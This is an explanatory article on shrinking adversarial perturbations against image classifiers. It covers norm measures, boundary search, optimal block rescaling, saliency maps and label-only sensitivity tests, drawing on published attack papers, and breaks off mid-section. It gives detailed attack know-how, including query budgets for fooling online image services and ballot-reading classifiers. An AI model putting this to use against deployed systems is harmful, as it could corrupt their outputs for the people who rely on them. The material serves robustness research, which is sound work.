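# Shrinking the l2 norm of an adversarial perturbation by concentrating or rescaling it over sensitive image regions

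## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why does its l2 norm matter?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image's pixel values that makes a classifier mislabel the image. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers use its overall size, often measured by the l2 norm, to judge how robust a classifier is. Attack methods often return larger perturbations than are needed to cause the error. Some researchers therefore reduce the l2 norm after an attack succeeds, by finding the image regions on which the wrong label depends and removing or weakening the change elsewhere.

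A classifier is a function C that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. To the function an image is just a long list of numbers: a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. An adversarial example is an altered image x' with C(x') ≠ C(x), where C(x) was correct. The perturbation is the difference between the two,

z = x' − x,

and many papers call it "noise". The survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, adds that an adversarial example should still resemble a valid input to a human. Attack algorithms usually ignore that clause while they run, because their starting points may look like television static.

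*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that a standard network labels a microwave after a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.7. If that perturbation were spread evenly over a 299 × 299 colour image, it would change each colour value by about a third of one grey level out of 255.

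### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Take an image of four pixels with values between 0 and 1, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), and an adversarial example x' = (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4). The perturbation is z = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Its l0 norm counts the changed values, its l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and its l-infinity norm is the largest single change. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images:

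‖z‖₂ = √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.5.

A second perturbation with the same l2 norm comes out quite differently on the other three measures.

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The l2 norm squares each change, so large changes contribute disproportionately. One value that moves by 0.4 adds as much to the squared norm as sixteen values that move by 0.1 each.

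In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner write that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to rank the metrics. Rony and colleagues keep the l2 norm partly because engineers already use it to compare image compression methods. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts looked at perturbed ballots and voted on which levels were still imperceptible. They settled on limits of 2 for the l2 norm, 20 for l1, 16/255 for l-infinity and a single pixel for l0. Perturbations within those limits looked different depending on the norm. A square pattern appeared under the l2 and l-infinity limits, while small l1 perturbations stayed fairly localised.

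### The minimum-norm problem

The attacker who wants the smallest perturbation has to solve this problem:

minimise ‖z‖₂ subject to C(x + z) ≠ C(x) and 0 ≤ x + z ≤ 1.

The second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. A different and easier problem fixes a limit ε in advance and asks for the most damaging perturbation with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε. Rony and colleagues explain that this is easier because when a step overshoots the limit, the attacker can scale the perturbation back to length ε and continue. When a step makes the label correct again, there is no such simple fix, because the set of images with a wrong label has no formula.

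The robust radius of a classifier at an image x is the l2 distance from x to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. An adversarial example at distance r proves that this radius is at most r. If the attacker halves the perturbation's norm and the result is still adversarial, this upper bound halves too. But failing to find a closer adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

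A better attack on the same classifier can show how loose such bounds are. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients, found perturbations about five times smaller than an earlier one-step method did on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), they were ten times smaller. The older distances therefore overestimated the robust radius by at least those factors.

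Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, is the best-known case of this mistake. It cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, and it looked like a solution until Carlini and Wagner showed that it had merely made the gradients vanish. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, then attacked distilled networks with an algorithm that needs no gradients. On MNIST the median squared distance per pixel value was 0.0042, against 0.0036 for an ordinary network, which makes the distance itself about 8% larger. On CIFAR-10 the distance was roughly 50% larger, so their description of the results as "fairly similar" fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. On both datasets, distillation gave far less protection than the 0.5% success rate had suggested.

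### What the attacker can see

An attacker's options depend on what they can learn about the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the output. A score-based attacker gets only the output scores, such as a probability for each label, and a decision-based attacker gets only the final label.

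*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on classifiers that label a ballot bubble as blank or filled. Suppose a trial change raises the probability of "filled" from 0.02 to 0.05. A score-based attacker sees the increase and learns that the change points the right way. A decision-based attacker sees only the label, which is "blank" both before and after, and learns very little. The paper also tests attacks that train a substitute model and use its gradients to build an adversarial example, which often fools the real classifier too, but not reliably.

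An attacker who can't see the model's internals has to learn about it by sending queries. A query is one input sent to the classifier and the answer it returns, and the number of queries needed is the main burden of score-based and decision-based attacks. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) notes that online services charge for each query and limit the rate (Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time), and that an operator may notice a stream of nearly identical images and block the sender.

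An attacker who sees only a model's output labels can need far more passes through the network. On a ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues counted about 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. Their own decision-based method, the Boundary Attack, took 1.2 million forward passes to converge, which is about eleven hours for one image at 1,800 requests a minute. They note that reaching a perturbation too small to notice takes far fewer passes.

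### From a large perturbation to a small one

White-box attackers typically start at the original image and perturb it more and more until the label changes. This is hard for decision-based attackers, who see only the label, because small changes near the original all leave the label unchanged. They therefore usually start with a perturbation so large that the classifier is already wrong, then shrink it while checking that the label stays wrong.

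A starting point is easy to find. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel at random and discard any image that still gets the original label. Chen and colleagues blend the original with random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label, can start from any photograph with that label. Shrinking the perturbation takes nearly all the queries. The Boundary Attack makes small random steps along the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes, while HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the boundary's orientation from many labels.

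Nearly all of these methods use boundary search, a binary search on the straight line between the original image and the adversarial example. The points on that line are x + s·z, where the scale s runs from 0 (the original) to 1 (the adversarial example). At each step, the attacker tests the midpoint of the current interval. If the label is wrong there, the midpoint becomes the new upper end; otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The search stops when the interval is narrow enough and returns the upper end, which always fools the classifier.

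Suppose the original image is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the adversarial example is (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Every value has changed by 0.6, so the l2 norm of the perturbation is 1.2. Suppose also that the classifier gives the wrong label exactly when the first pixel exceeds 0.41, and that the attacker can't see this rule.

| Query | Scale tested | First pixel | Label | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
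| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | correct | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.425 | wrong | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.3875 | correct | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

After four queries the attacker keeps the scale 0.375, and the norm has dropped from 1.2 to 0.45. Each query halves the interval, so a precise scale takes few queries. HopSkipJumpAttack stops at a relative width of d^(−3/2), where d is the number of values in the image, as summarised in *PopSkipJump* (2021). For a 224 × 224 colour image, this takes 26 queries.

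More queries on the same line would reduce the norm to 0.42 at best. The robust radius in this example is 0.21, half as much, because only the first pixel matters and the changes to the other three are useless. Boundary search scales the perturbation at every pixel by the same factor, so it shrinks useless changes at the same rate as useful ones and never eliminates them. Shi, Wang and Han (2019) conclude in *Curls & Whey* that once the search on the line is done, any further reduction probably lies in a direction other than z. A smaller limitation is that if the line crosses the decision boundary several times, the search may not find the crossing nearest the original.

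### How to read the reported distances

Because a single adversarial example gives information about only one image, researchers compare attacks by running each on many images with the same number of queries. They keep the closest adversarial example found for each image and report the median or mean l2 distance. *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021) includes the query limit in its definition of the minimum-norm problem.

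Fixing the number matters because rankings change along the way. These are the median l2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

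The Opt attack, another decision-based method, is well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000. These differences are big enough to deserve some weight, even with a sample of only 100 images.

The median and mean distances can also differ widely. In one test by Shi, Han and colleagues, an existing attack on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of square pieces) reached a median distance of 2.36 and a mean of 10.55. Most images needed only small perturbations, but some kept very large ones that raised the mean and would not have shown up in the median alone. Chen and colleagues also plot the share of images for which the attack gets below a given distance, which can be used to calculate accuracy under attack. If a classifier is right on 90% of images and the attack succeeds within the distance limit on 40% of those, accuracy under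 attack is 54%.

The l2 distances reported in different papers may not be directly comparable, because they depend on image size and pixel scale. The l2 norm adds up over all values, so the same distance means less change per pixel in a larger image. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of values, gives the typical change per value. On CIFAR-10, where images have 32 × 32 pixels, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance at 1,000 queries is 0.559. That is a typical change of about 2.6 grey levels out of 255, but on a 224 × 224 image the same distance would be less than 0.4 grey levels. Pixel scale matters even more, since an l2 distance is 255 times larger when values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1.

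Some papers do not report the l2 distance itself. Brendel and colleagues report the median squared distance divided by d, the number of values in the image, and get 0.0000001 for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50. For a 224 × 224 colour image on the 0-to-1 scale, that would be an l2 distance of about 0.12.

The norm also depends on the classifier and the set of images, even when image size and scale are equal. The random starting perturbations of Shi, Han and colleagues had a median norm of 40.5 for one transformer design on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories, and 96.3 for the same design on the standard ImageNet. They also round every adversarial example to whole grey levels before sending it to the classifier, as an ordinary image file requires. Without rounding, an attacker can report changes of a fraction of a grey level, which may vanish when the image is saved.

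## Why can a perturbation that already works be made smaller?

A working perturbation can be made smaller when some parts of it add more to the norm than they contribute to the wrong label. Boundary search does not correct this imbalance. If the classifier is close to linear near the image, a short calculation shows how much the norm can be reduced.

In a linear classifier, each unit of change in a pixel value shifts the decision by a fixed amount, and the shifts from all pixels add up. The gradient w lists these amounts. A perturbation z therefore shifts the decision by w·z in total, and the label changes once w·z reaches m, the correct label's lead on the original image.

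Now divide the perturbation into blocks that share no pixels, and let z_i be the part in block i. Each block has a squared norm and an effect on the decision:

n_i = ‖z_i‖₂² and c_i = w·z_i.

Suppose the attacker multiplies each block by its own scale s_i, where 1 leaves the block unchanged and 0 removes it. The squared norm becomes Σs_i²n_i and the total effect becomes Σs_ic_i, which must be at least m.

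With a single scale for all blocks, the smallest one that works is m/Σc_i, and the squared norm is

m²·Σn_i / (Σc_i)².

A perfectly precise boundary search ends here. With separate scales the attacker can do better. A small increase in s_i adds effect at the rate c_i and squared norm at the rate 2s_in_i. If one block offers more effect per unit of squared norm than another, the attacker gains by strengthening the first and weakening the second. The gains stop when the ratio is the same everywhere, which means that s_i is proportional to c_i/n_i. The total effect must equal m, so the squared norm is

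m² / Σ(c_i²/n_i).

This is never larger than the result of uniform scaling. That follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σa_ib_i)² ≤ Σa_i²·Σb_i² for any two lists of numbers. Setting a_i = c_i/√n_i and b_i = √n_i gives (Σc_i)² ≤ Σ(c_i²/n_i)·Σn_i. The two results are equal only if c_i/n_i is the same in every block.

The reduction therefore depends on how uneven the blocks are. For blocks of equal norm, the optimal norm is the uniformly scaled norm divided by √(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the effects divided by their mean. The norm falls by about 11% if v is 0.5 and about 29% if v is 1. A block with a negative effect pushes towards the correct label, so the formula gives it a negative scale, which reverses the perturbation there. An attacker who can only weaken blocks should remove the perturbation from that block.

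### How this relates to the smallest possible perturbation

The allocation formula is a special case of a result in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), although that paper does not discuss blocks of an existing perturbation. It derives the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's label when the attacker may only use directions from a given subspace. That perturbation's length is m divided by the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace. The perturbations that an attacker can reach by rescaling fixed blocks form such a subspace, with one dimension per block. The gradient's component along block i has length |c_i|/√n_i, so the squared length of the projection is Σ(c_i²/n_i), and the two formulas agree exactly.

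Dividing the blocks further can lower the minimum norm but never raise it, because the attacker can still give both halves of a divided block the same scale. At the extreme, every pixel value is its own block. If the starting perturbation is nonzero everywhere, c_i²/n_i is then w_i², and the minimum norm is m/‖w‖₂, the robust radius of a linear classifier. The resulting perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so rescaling can't shrink a perturbation that already follows the gradient exactly. Rony and colleagues describe this situation geometrically. Where the decision boundary is tangent to a sphere around the original image, their attack's gradient step points in the same direction as the perturbation, and only the length is left to adjust.

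Even the best rescaling of a few large blocks can leave a perturbation much longer than the robust radius. Fawzi and colleagues prove that in a random subspace with k of the d dimensions, the smallest successful perturbation is typically about √(d/k) times the robust radius. This factor is 10 for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, and on the order of 200 for four random directions in a 224 × 224 colour image. The blocks of a successful perturbation are not random directions, since together they already fool the classifier, but a perturbation made of random noise is still noise after four blocks of it are rescaled.

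Searching fewer dimensions helps an attacker with few queries, because there is less to estimate. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, tested a decision-based attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, once over all directions and once over only smooth, low-frequency patterns. At 1,000 queries, the restriction cut the median l2 distance from 11.76 to 8.16. At 20,000 queries, it made little difference (1.06 against 1.01). The same trade-off applies to block size, although this experiment tested low-frequency patterns rather than blocks.

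### When removing a block pays

Removing a block saves its squared norm but loses its effect, so the attacker may have to scale up the rest to compensate. Let q be the block's share of the total squared norm and p its share of the total effect. Without the block, the remaining effect is a fraction 1 − p of the old one, and the attacker must multiply the other blocks by 1/(1 − p). The new squared norm is (1 − q)/(1 − p)² times the old one. Removal therefore pays when

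p < 1 − √(1 − q).

| Share of squared norm, q | Removal pays if the share of effect is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 29.3% |

Removing a small block shrinks the perturbation only if the block's share p of the effect is less than about half its share q of the squared norm. Removal saves q, but scaling up the rest to replace the lost effect adds about 2p. A block that is only slightly worse than average is therefore better kept, perhaps at a lower scale.

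This condition compares perturbations that both lie on the decision boundary, so the attacker should compare norms after boundary search. If a perturbation goes well past the boundary, an attacker who only checks whether the label is still wrong can mistake a harmful change for an improvement. Take ten identical blocks, each with norm 1 and effect 1, and a threshold of 8. Removing one block keeps the label wrong and cuts the norm from 3.16 to 3, but boundary search can then reduce the norm only to 2.67, compared with 2.53 if all ten blocks are kept.

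### An example with four blocks

Suppose a perturbation has four blocks, each with l2 norm 1, their effects are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 8. The effects add up to exactly 8, so boundary search can't reduce the l2 norm. The last column of the table gives the l1 norm in units of one original block's l1 norm, which is the same for all four blocks here.

| What the attacker does | Scales | l2 norm | l1 norm |
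|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Removes the last block | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.732 | 3 |
| Keeps the two strongest and rescales | 1.143, 1.143, 0, 0 | 1.616 | 2.286 |
| Keeps only the strongest and rescales | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scales in proportion to effect | 1.231, 0.923, 0.308, 0 | 1.569 | 2.462 |

The last block has no effect, so an attacker can remove it without scaling up the others. The third block then accounts for one third of the squared norm and one eighth of the effect. That is below the limit of 18.4%, so removing it also reduces the norm, even after the attacker scales up the other two blocks to restore the lost effect. The second block accounts for 43% of the remaining effect, well above the limit of 29.3%. An attacker who removes it has to double the first block's original values, which brings the norm back to 2.

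Removal and uniform rescaling together achieve about 89% of the possible reduction here. The optimal perturbation restores the third block at less than a third of its original strength. At full strength, this block increased the norm too much for what it contributed, but a very small perturbation in any block adds almost nothing to the squared norm.

### Why the l1 norm favours concentration

Under the l1 norm, the best choice is to put the whole perturbation into the block where each unit has the most effect, because every unit added to a block increases the norm by the same amount. Doubling a block quadruples its squared l2 norm, however, so each further unit in that block adds more to the squared norm than the one before, and it becomes worthwhile to use weaker blocks too.

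One formula covers both cases. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states a result by Melachrinoudis for the shortest path from a point to a flat boundary under any lp norm with p ≥ 1. The change to pixel value i is proportional to |w_i|^(q−1), where q now satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the l2 norm the exponent is 1, so each change is proportional to the size of the gradient at that pixel value. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the pixel value with the largest gradient. For the l-infinity norm the exponent is 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves the matching result for a fixed budget and points out that when several pixel values tie for the largest gradient, an l1 attacker can split the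 budget among them in any proportion.

In practice, l1 attacks concentrate their changes, but they can often succeed without doing so. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far three l1 attacks could change any single pixel value while keeping the total l1 budget fixed. They tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained classifier. In each, some limit of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The median share preserved was 97%, while the median largest change to a pixel value fell by about 80%.

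They also measured "effective support", the squared l1 norm divided by the squared l2 norm, which is roughly the number of values that carry the perturbation. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, at nearly equal l1 norms, the limit raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770, which by definition corresponds to an l2 norm almost three times smaller. A perturbation concentrated on a few pixels can thus be poor by the l2 measure, even when its l1 norm is small.

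### Where the linear picture fails

The allocation formula does not account for the limits on pixel values. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, however sensitive the classifier is to it. Once a block reaches its limit, the attacker has to hold it there and divide the remaining effect among the others in proportion to c_i/n_i. In the four-block example, the optimum rises only from 1.569 to 1.583 if no block may exceed 1.1 times its original strength. If no block may exceed its original strength, the best result is 1.732, which simple removal also achieves.

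*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) accounts for the pixel limits in each linear step by finding the closest point that is both on the flat boundary and within the valid range. For the l1 norm, Rahmati and colleagues push the values with the largest estimated gradients to the ends of their range and use binary search to find how few they need to change. With 10,000 queries, they fooled the classifier on 91% of images by changing a median of 2.36% of the values, compared with 0.23% for a white-box attack.

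It also matters when an attack limits the change to each pixel. Shirian and colleagues compared applying a limit of 16/255 throughout an attack with clipping the largest changes to that limit after the attack finished. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, one attack's success rate was about 92% with the limit in place throughout and 47% with clipping afterwards. For an attack designed to find minimum-norm perturbations, the figures were about 92% and 4%. The linear model predicts this larger drop because a minimum-norm perturbation only just crosses the decision boundary, so the attacker has to make up for any effect lost to clipping by changing the image elsewhere.

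Steering more of the perturbation towards sensitive pixels can also make an attack less successful. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, gave a white-box attack an extra reward for changing pixels with large gradients, under a fixed l1 budget and a limit on each pixel. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 10.2% without the reward to 20.6% with a moderate reward, then fell to 14.7% with a stronger one, even though the perturbation became more concentrated. Part of the benefit did not depend on sensitivity, since basing the reward on a randomly shuffled gradient map also raised success, from 10.2% to 14.2%. The experiment measured success at a fixed l1 budget, so it is only indirect evidence about the l2 norm.

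Curved decision boundaries cause a different problem, because the effects c_i change as the perturbation shrinks. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, so a smaller ball means stronger curvature. To extend their √(d/k) rule to curved boundaries with 1% of the dimensions, they need this ball's radius to be about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. They did not measure the curvature directly because this is hard in so many dimensions. In two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers, they saw very little curvature except at junctions where regions of different labels meet. With 1% of the dimensions, the rule also predicted the measured distances with an average error of 4% on two ImageNet networks and 10% on a small CIFAR-10 network.

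That is good evidence for the linear model close to the original image, but much weaker evidence for it at the distant starting points of decision-based attacks, where a block may matter at first and be useless by the time the norm has dropped. The attacker can handle this by repeating the calculation. Rahmati and colleagues treat the boundary as flat at the current adversarial example, move to the best point under that assumption, and then estimate the boundary's direction again. They prove that this converges to the minimum l2 distance if the curvature is small enough and the estimates are exact. Of the three schedules they tested, the best used about 40% more queries in each round than in the one before, and the worst spent all queries on a single estimate.

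Even at a fixed distance from the original, the combined effect of several blocks may differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measures this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each pixel with its average contribution over all possible combinations of the others. It defines a group's interaction as the credit the group receives as a single unit minus the sum of its members' separate credits, which is always zero for a linear classifier. In deep networks, the paper reports groups of pixels that worked together, for example two pixels that did little alone but formed part of a curve that helped to fool the network.

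Interactions between blocks can mislead an attacker who tests them one at a time. If two blocks have the same effect and either is enough to cause the misclassification, removing only one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both restores the correct label. If two blocks work only as a pair, each appears to carry the whole effect, so the attacker counts that effect twice. Testing each removal with all earlier removals already in place avoids the first mistake. It doesn't guarantee the best final set of blocks, because the result can depend on the order of the tests.

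## How can one tell which pixels or blocks matter to the classifier?

To decide which blocks to keep, an attacker needs each block's squared norm and its effect on the decision. The attacker can compute the squared norm from the perturbation without querying the classifier. The effect depends on the classifier, and how well the attacker can measure it depends on whether they have gradients, scores or only labels.

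### With gradients

An attacker with access to gradients can estimate a block's effect c_i by multiplying the margin's gradient with respect to each pixel value by that value's perturbation, then summing the products over the block. The margin is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all pixels.

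In a deep network the gradient changes as the attacker removes perturbation, so a single gradient at the adversarial example predicts the effect of small reductions better than that of complete removals. To reduce this error, Wang and colleagues split each pixel's perturbation into equal slices, add a random subset of all the slices to the original image, and multiply each pixel's gradient at that point by its slice. The average over many subsets approximates the Shapley value. The number of gradient computations grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the computation needed for an exact calculation doubles with every extra pixel.

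Many attacks instead use a saliency map, which shows how strongly the classifier responds to each pixel of the original image. Shirian and Vadaei take the gradient of the correct label's score, average its absolute value over the three colour channels, and cap the top 0.5% of pixels so that isolated spikes don't dominate. *Beyond Explainability* (Kumar, Ben Daya and colleagues, 2019) uses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

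Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, use a coarser guide, a class-activation map built from the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps each respond to some visual pattern. They weight each feature map by its average gradient for the correct label, add the weighted maps and keep only the positive values. They then perturb only the pixels where the resulting map exceeds a threshold.

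### Why a saliency map can mislead

An attacker who wants to shrink a perturbation needs to know how its parts affect the classifier, whereas a saliency map describes only the original image. Here are three pixels with their margin gradients.

| Pixel | Gradient | Perturbation | Saliency | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | −2 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

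The saliency map ranks B above C. But the perturbation at B pushes towards the correct label, and removing it raises the total effect from 0.1 to 0.7. The map does not account for the sign of the gradient or the perturbation itself.

Maps for the correct label also miss the pixels that raise the wrong label's score, and there can be many of them. Wang and colleagues divided targeted perturbations into groups of interacting pixels and removed one group at a time. In normally trained networks, 32% to 63% of the groups mainly lowered the correct label's score, depending on the network and dataset. The rest mainly raised the target label's score.

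A perturbation also doesn't have to sit on the object in the image. In the same networks, between 31% and 44% of the groups lay mainly in the background, even though the researchers had cropped the images to the object. In adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples, the background share fell to between 10% and 21%. Qian and colleagues mention a more extreme case, an attack called LaVAN that fooled an ImageNet network by changing 2% of the pixels, none of them on the main object. Background pixels can therefore decide the label, but because LaVAN doesn't limit the size of its changes, it doesn't show that they can do so at a low l2 norm.

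Using a saliency map still works better than using none. Shirian and Vadaei tested theirs against a reversed map that steered the perturbation towards the least sensitive pixels. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of images with the real map, 23.4% with the reversed map and 24.0% with no map. On CIFAR-10, even the reversed map raised the success rate, from 10.2% with no map to 14.5%, but the real map raised it further, to 19.6%. Shirian and Vadaei do not claim that gradients at the original image are the best guide.

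They also found that three standard attacks hardly follow the map. The attacks put only about 11% of their total absolute change into the most sensitive 10% of pixels, although the experiment's per-pixel limit would have allowed roughly 30%. If a finished perturbation is spread this evenly while the gradients are uneven, rescaling it should reduce its norm under the linear model.

Kumar and colleagues used the saliency map to choose the starting pixels for an evolutionary search that attacks an image by changing a single pixel. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average number of search rounds from 36 to 2.4. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two averages seem to cover different numbers of images. Dividing the total times by the average times gives 100 images for the ordinary search and only about 65 for the guided one. If the missing images were the difficult ones, part of the speed-up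 comes from leaving them out. On a set derived from ImageNet, where the image counts are closer, the rounds fell only from 9.5 to 7.3.

Importance can also be measured without a sensitivity map, but this takes much more computation. Wang and colleagues divided each image into 8 × 8 regions and repeatedly ran a complete attack, each time allowing changes in only some of the regions. A region is important if changing it lets the attack succeed with a smaller norm. For an l2 attack, the important regions resembled those where the perturbation was already large. This fits the linear model, in which the smallest l2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient. For an l-infinity attack, the important regions were much the same, but the perturbation was nearly uniform, so its size did not show where they were. The numerical comparison covers only ten images, but it suggests that the size of the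 perturbation from a good white-box l2 attack is a rough map of sensitivity. A decision-based attacker can't use its random starting noise this way, because the noise has about the same size everywhere.

### With scores

A score-based attacker can restore the original pixels in one block i, send the image to the classifier and record how far the margin falls. For a linear classifier, the fall equals c_i. A 224 × 224 image divided into a 14 × 14 grid of blocks takes 197 queries, one for each of the 196 blocks and one for the complete adversarial example.

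If the classifier returns probabilities, the attacker should compare their logarithms, because restoring an important block may barely change the wrong label's probability when it is already 0.999. In a standard classifier, the logarithm of the ratio between the wrong and correct labels' probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores, so it doesn't flatten out in this way.

The attacker can also add one block of the perturbation to the original image and record how far the margin rises. For a linear classifier, this rise equals the drop in margin when the same block is removed from the full perturbation. If the two amounts differ, the block's effect depends on what the other blocks contain.

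### With labels only

When the attacker sees only labels, restoring a block usually changes nothing visible. Shi and colleagues therefore measure how far the attacker can weaken a block before the label becomes correct. They multiply the perturbation inside the block by a ratio κ between 0 and 1 and leave the rest of the perturbation alone:

z̃(κ) = κ·z inside the block, and z outside it.

The block's sensitivity is the smallest κ for which C(x + z̃(κ)) ≠ C(x). At a sensitivity of 0, the attacker can remove the block's perturbation and the label stays wrong. At 0.3, the attacker has to keep 30% of the block's perturbation, and at 1, any reduction brings back the correct label.

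Binary search finds κ, just as boundary search finds the scale of a whole perturbation. Ten queries determine κ to within about 0.001. For 14 × 14 blocks, this takes 1,960 queries, nearly twice the 1,000 that Shi and colleagues allow for a complete attack in several of their tests. They say that searching every block this way takes too many queries, and they use the full measurement only to draw maps. Their removal algorithm instead runs a single yes-or-no test on each block.

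The attacker can save some of these queries by testing κ = 0 first, which settles each fully removable block with one query. If half the blocks are removable, the total falls to 98 + 98 × 10 = 1,078, or slightly more if the other blocks need the same precision as before. Eight halvings are also enough if the attacker rounds images to whole grey levels, because changing κ by 1/256 changes each pixel value by less than one level.

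### What κ depends on

The linear model shows that κ depends on more than the block. Let s be the surplus, the amount by which the perturbation's total effect exceeds the threshold m. Weakening block i to κ loses (1 − κ)c_i of effect, and the label stays wrong as long as this loss is at most s. The sensitivity is therefore

κ_min = 1 − s/c_i if c_i > s, and 0 otherwise.

The four-block example from the previous section had effects 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a threshold of 8. The table shows what happens to the sensitivities if the attacker starts with a stronger version of the same perturbation.

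| Strength | Effects | Surplus | Sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.25 | 5, 3.75, 1.25, 0 | 2 | 0.6, 0.47, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 8, 6, 2, 0 | 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With no surplus, all three useful blocks have a sensitivity of 1, although one has four times the effect of another. With a large surplus, every block looks removable. Only the middle row distinguishes the two strongest blocks from each other and from the rest. An attacker who wants a ranking should therefore measure κ when the perturbation is moderately past the decision boundary, rather than right after a precise boundary search.

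The last row also shows why blocks that can be removed one at a time may not be removable together. Each single-block test relies on the same surplus of 8. Removing both of the strongest blocks leaves an effect of 2, far below the threshold, even though this classifier is linear and the blocks' effects add up.

Sensitivity also doesn't account for the block's norm. This hardly matters for random starting noise, where blocks of equal size have nearly equal norms, but later the attacker has to weigh sensitivity against norm.

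### When binary search misses the smallest κ

Binary search assumes the label changes only once as κ falls. Suppose the label is wrong for κ above 0.7, correct between 0.2 and 0.7, and wrong again below 0.2. The true sensitivity is 0. The search finds the correct label at 0.5, discards all smaller values and ends near 0.7, so a removable block looks highly sensitive.

The search can only err by overestimating the sensitivity, because the upper end of the interval always has a wrong label. An overestimate makes the attacker miss a possible reduction, but the example stays adversarial. Testing κ = 0 first catches the case above, but not one where the second range of wrong labels lies strictly between 0 and 0.7.

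How often this happens is hard to judge. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the decision boundaries of modern networks as highly non-linear, with narrow regions of sharp curvature. Fawzi and colleagues saw low curvature near natural images, but this is only weak evidence that curvature is also low around starting noise much further out. An attacker can check a few blocks by testing evenly spaced values of κ.

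### Do sensitive blocks make uniform steps fail?

Shi and colleagues use κ to explain why the Boundary Attack becomes less efficient as it goes on. Each step of the attack combines a random change to the whole image with a small move towards the original. The step fails if the classifier then labels the image correctly.

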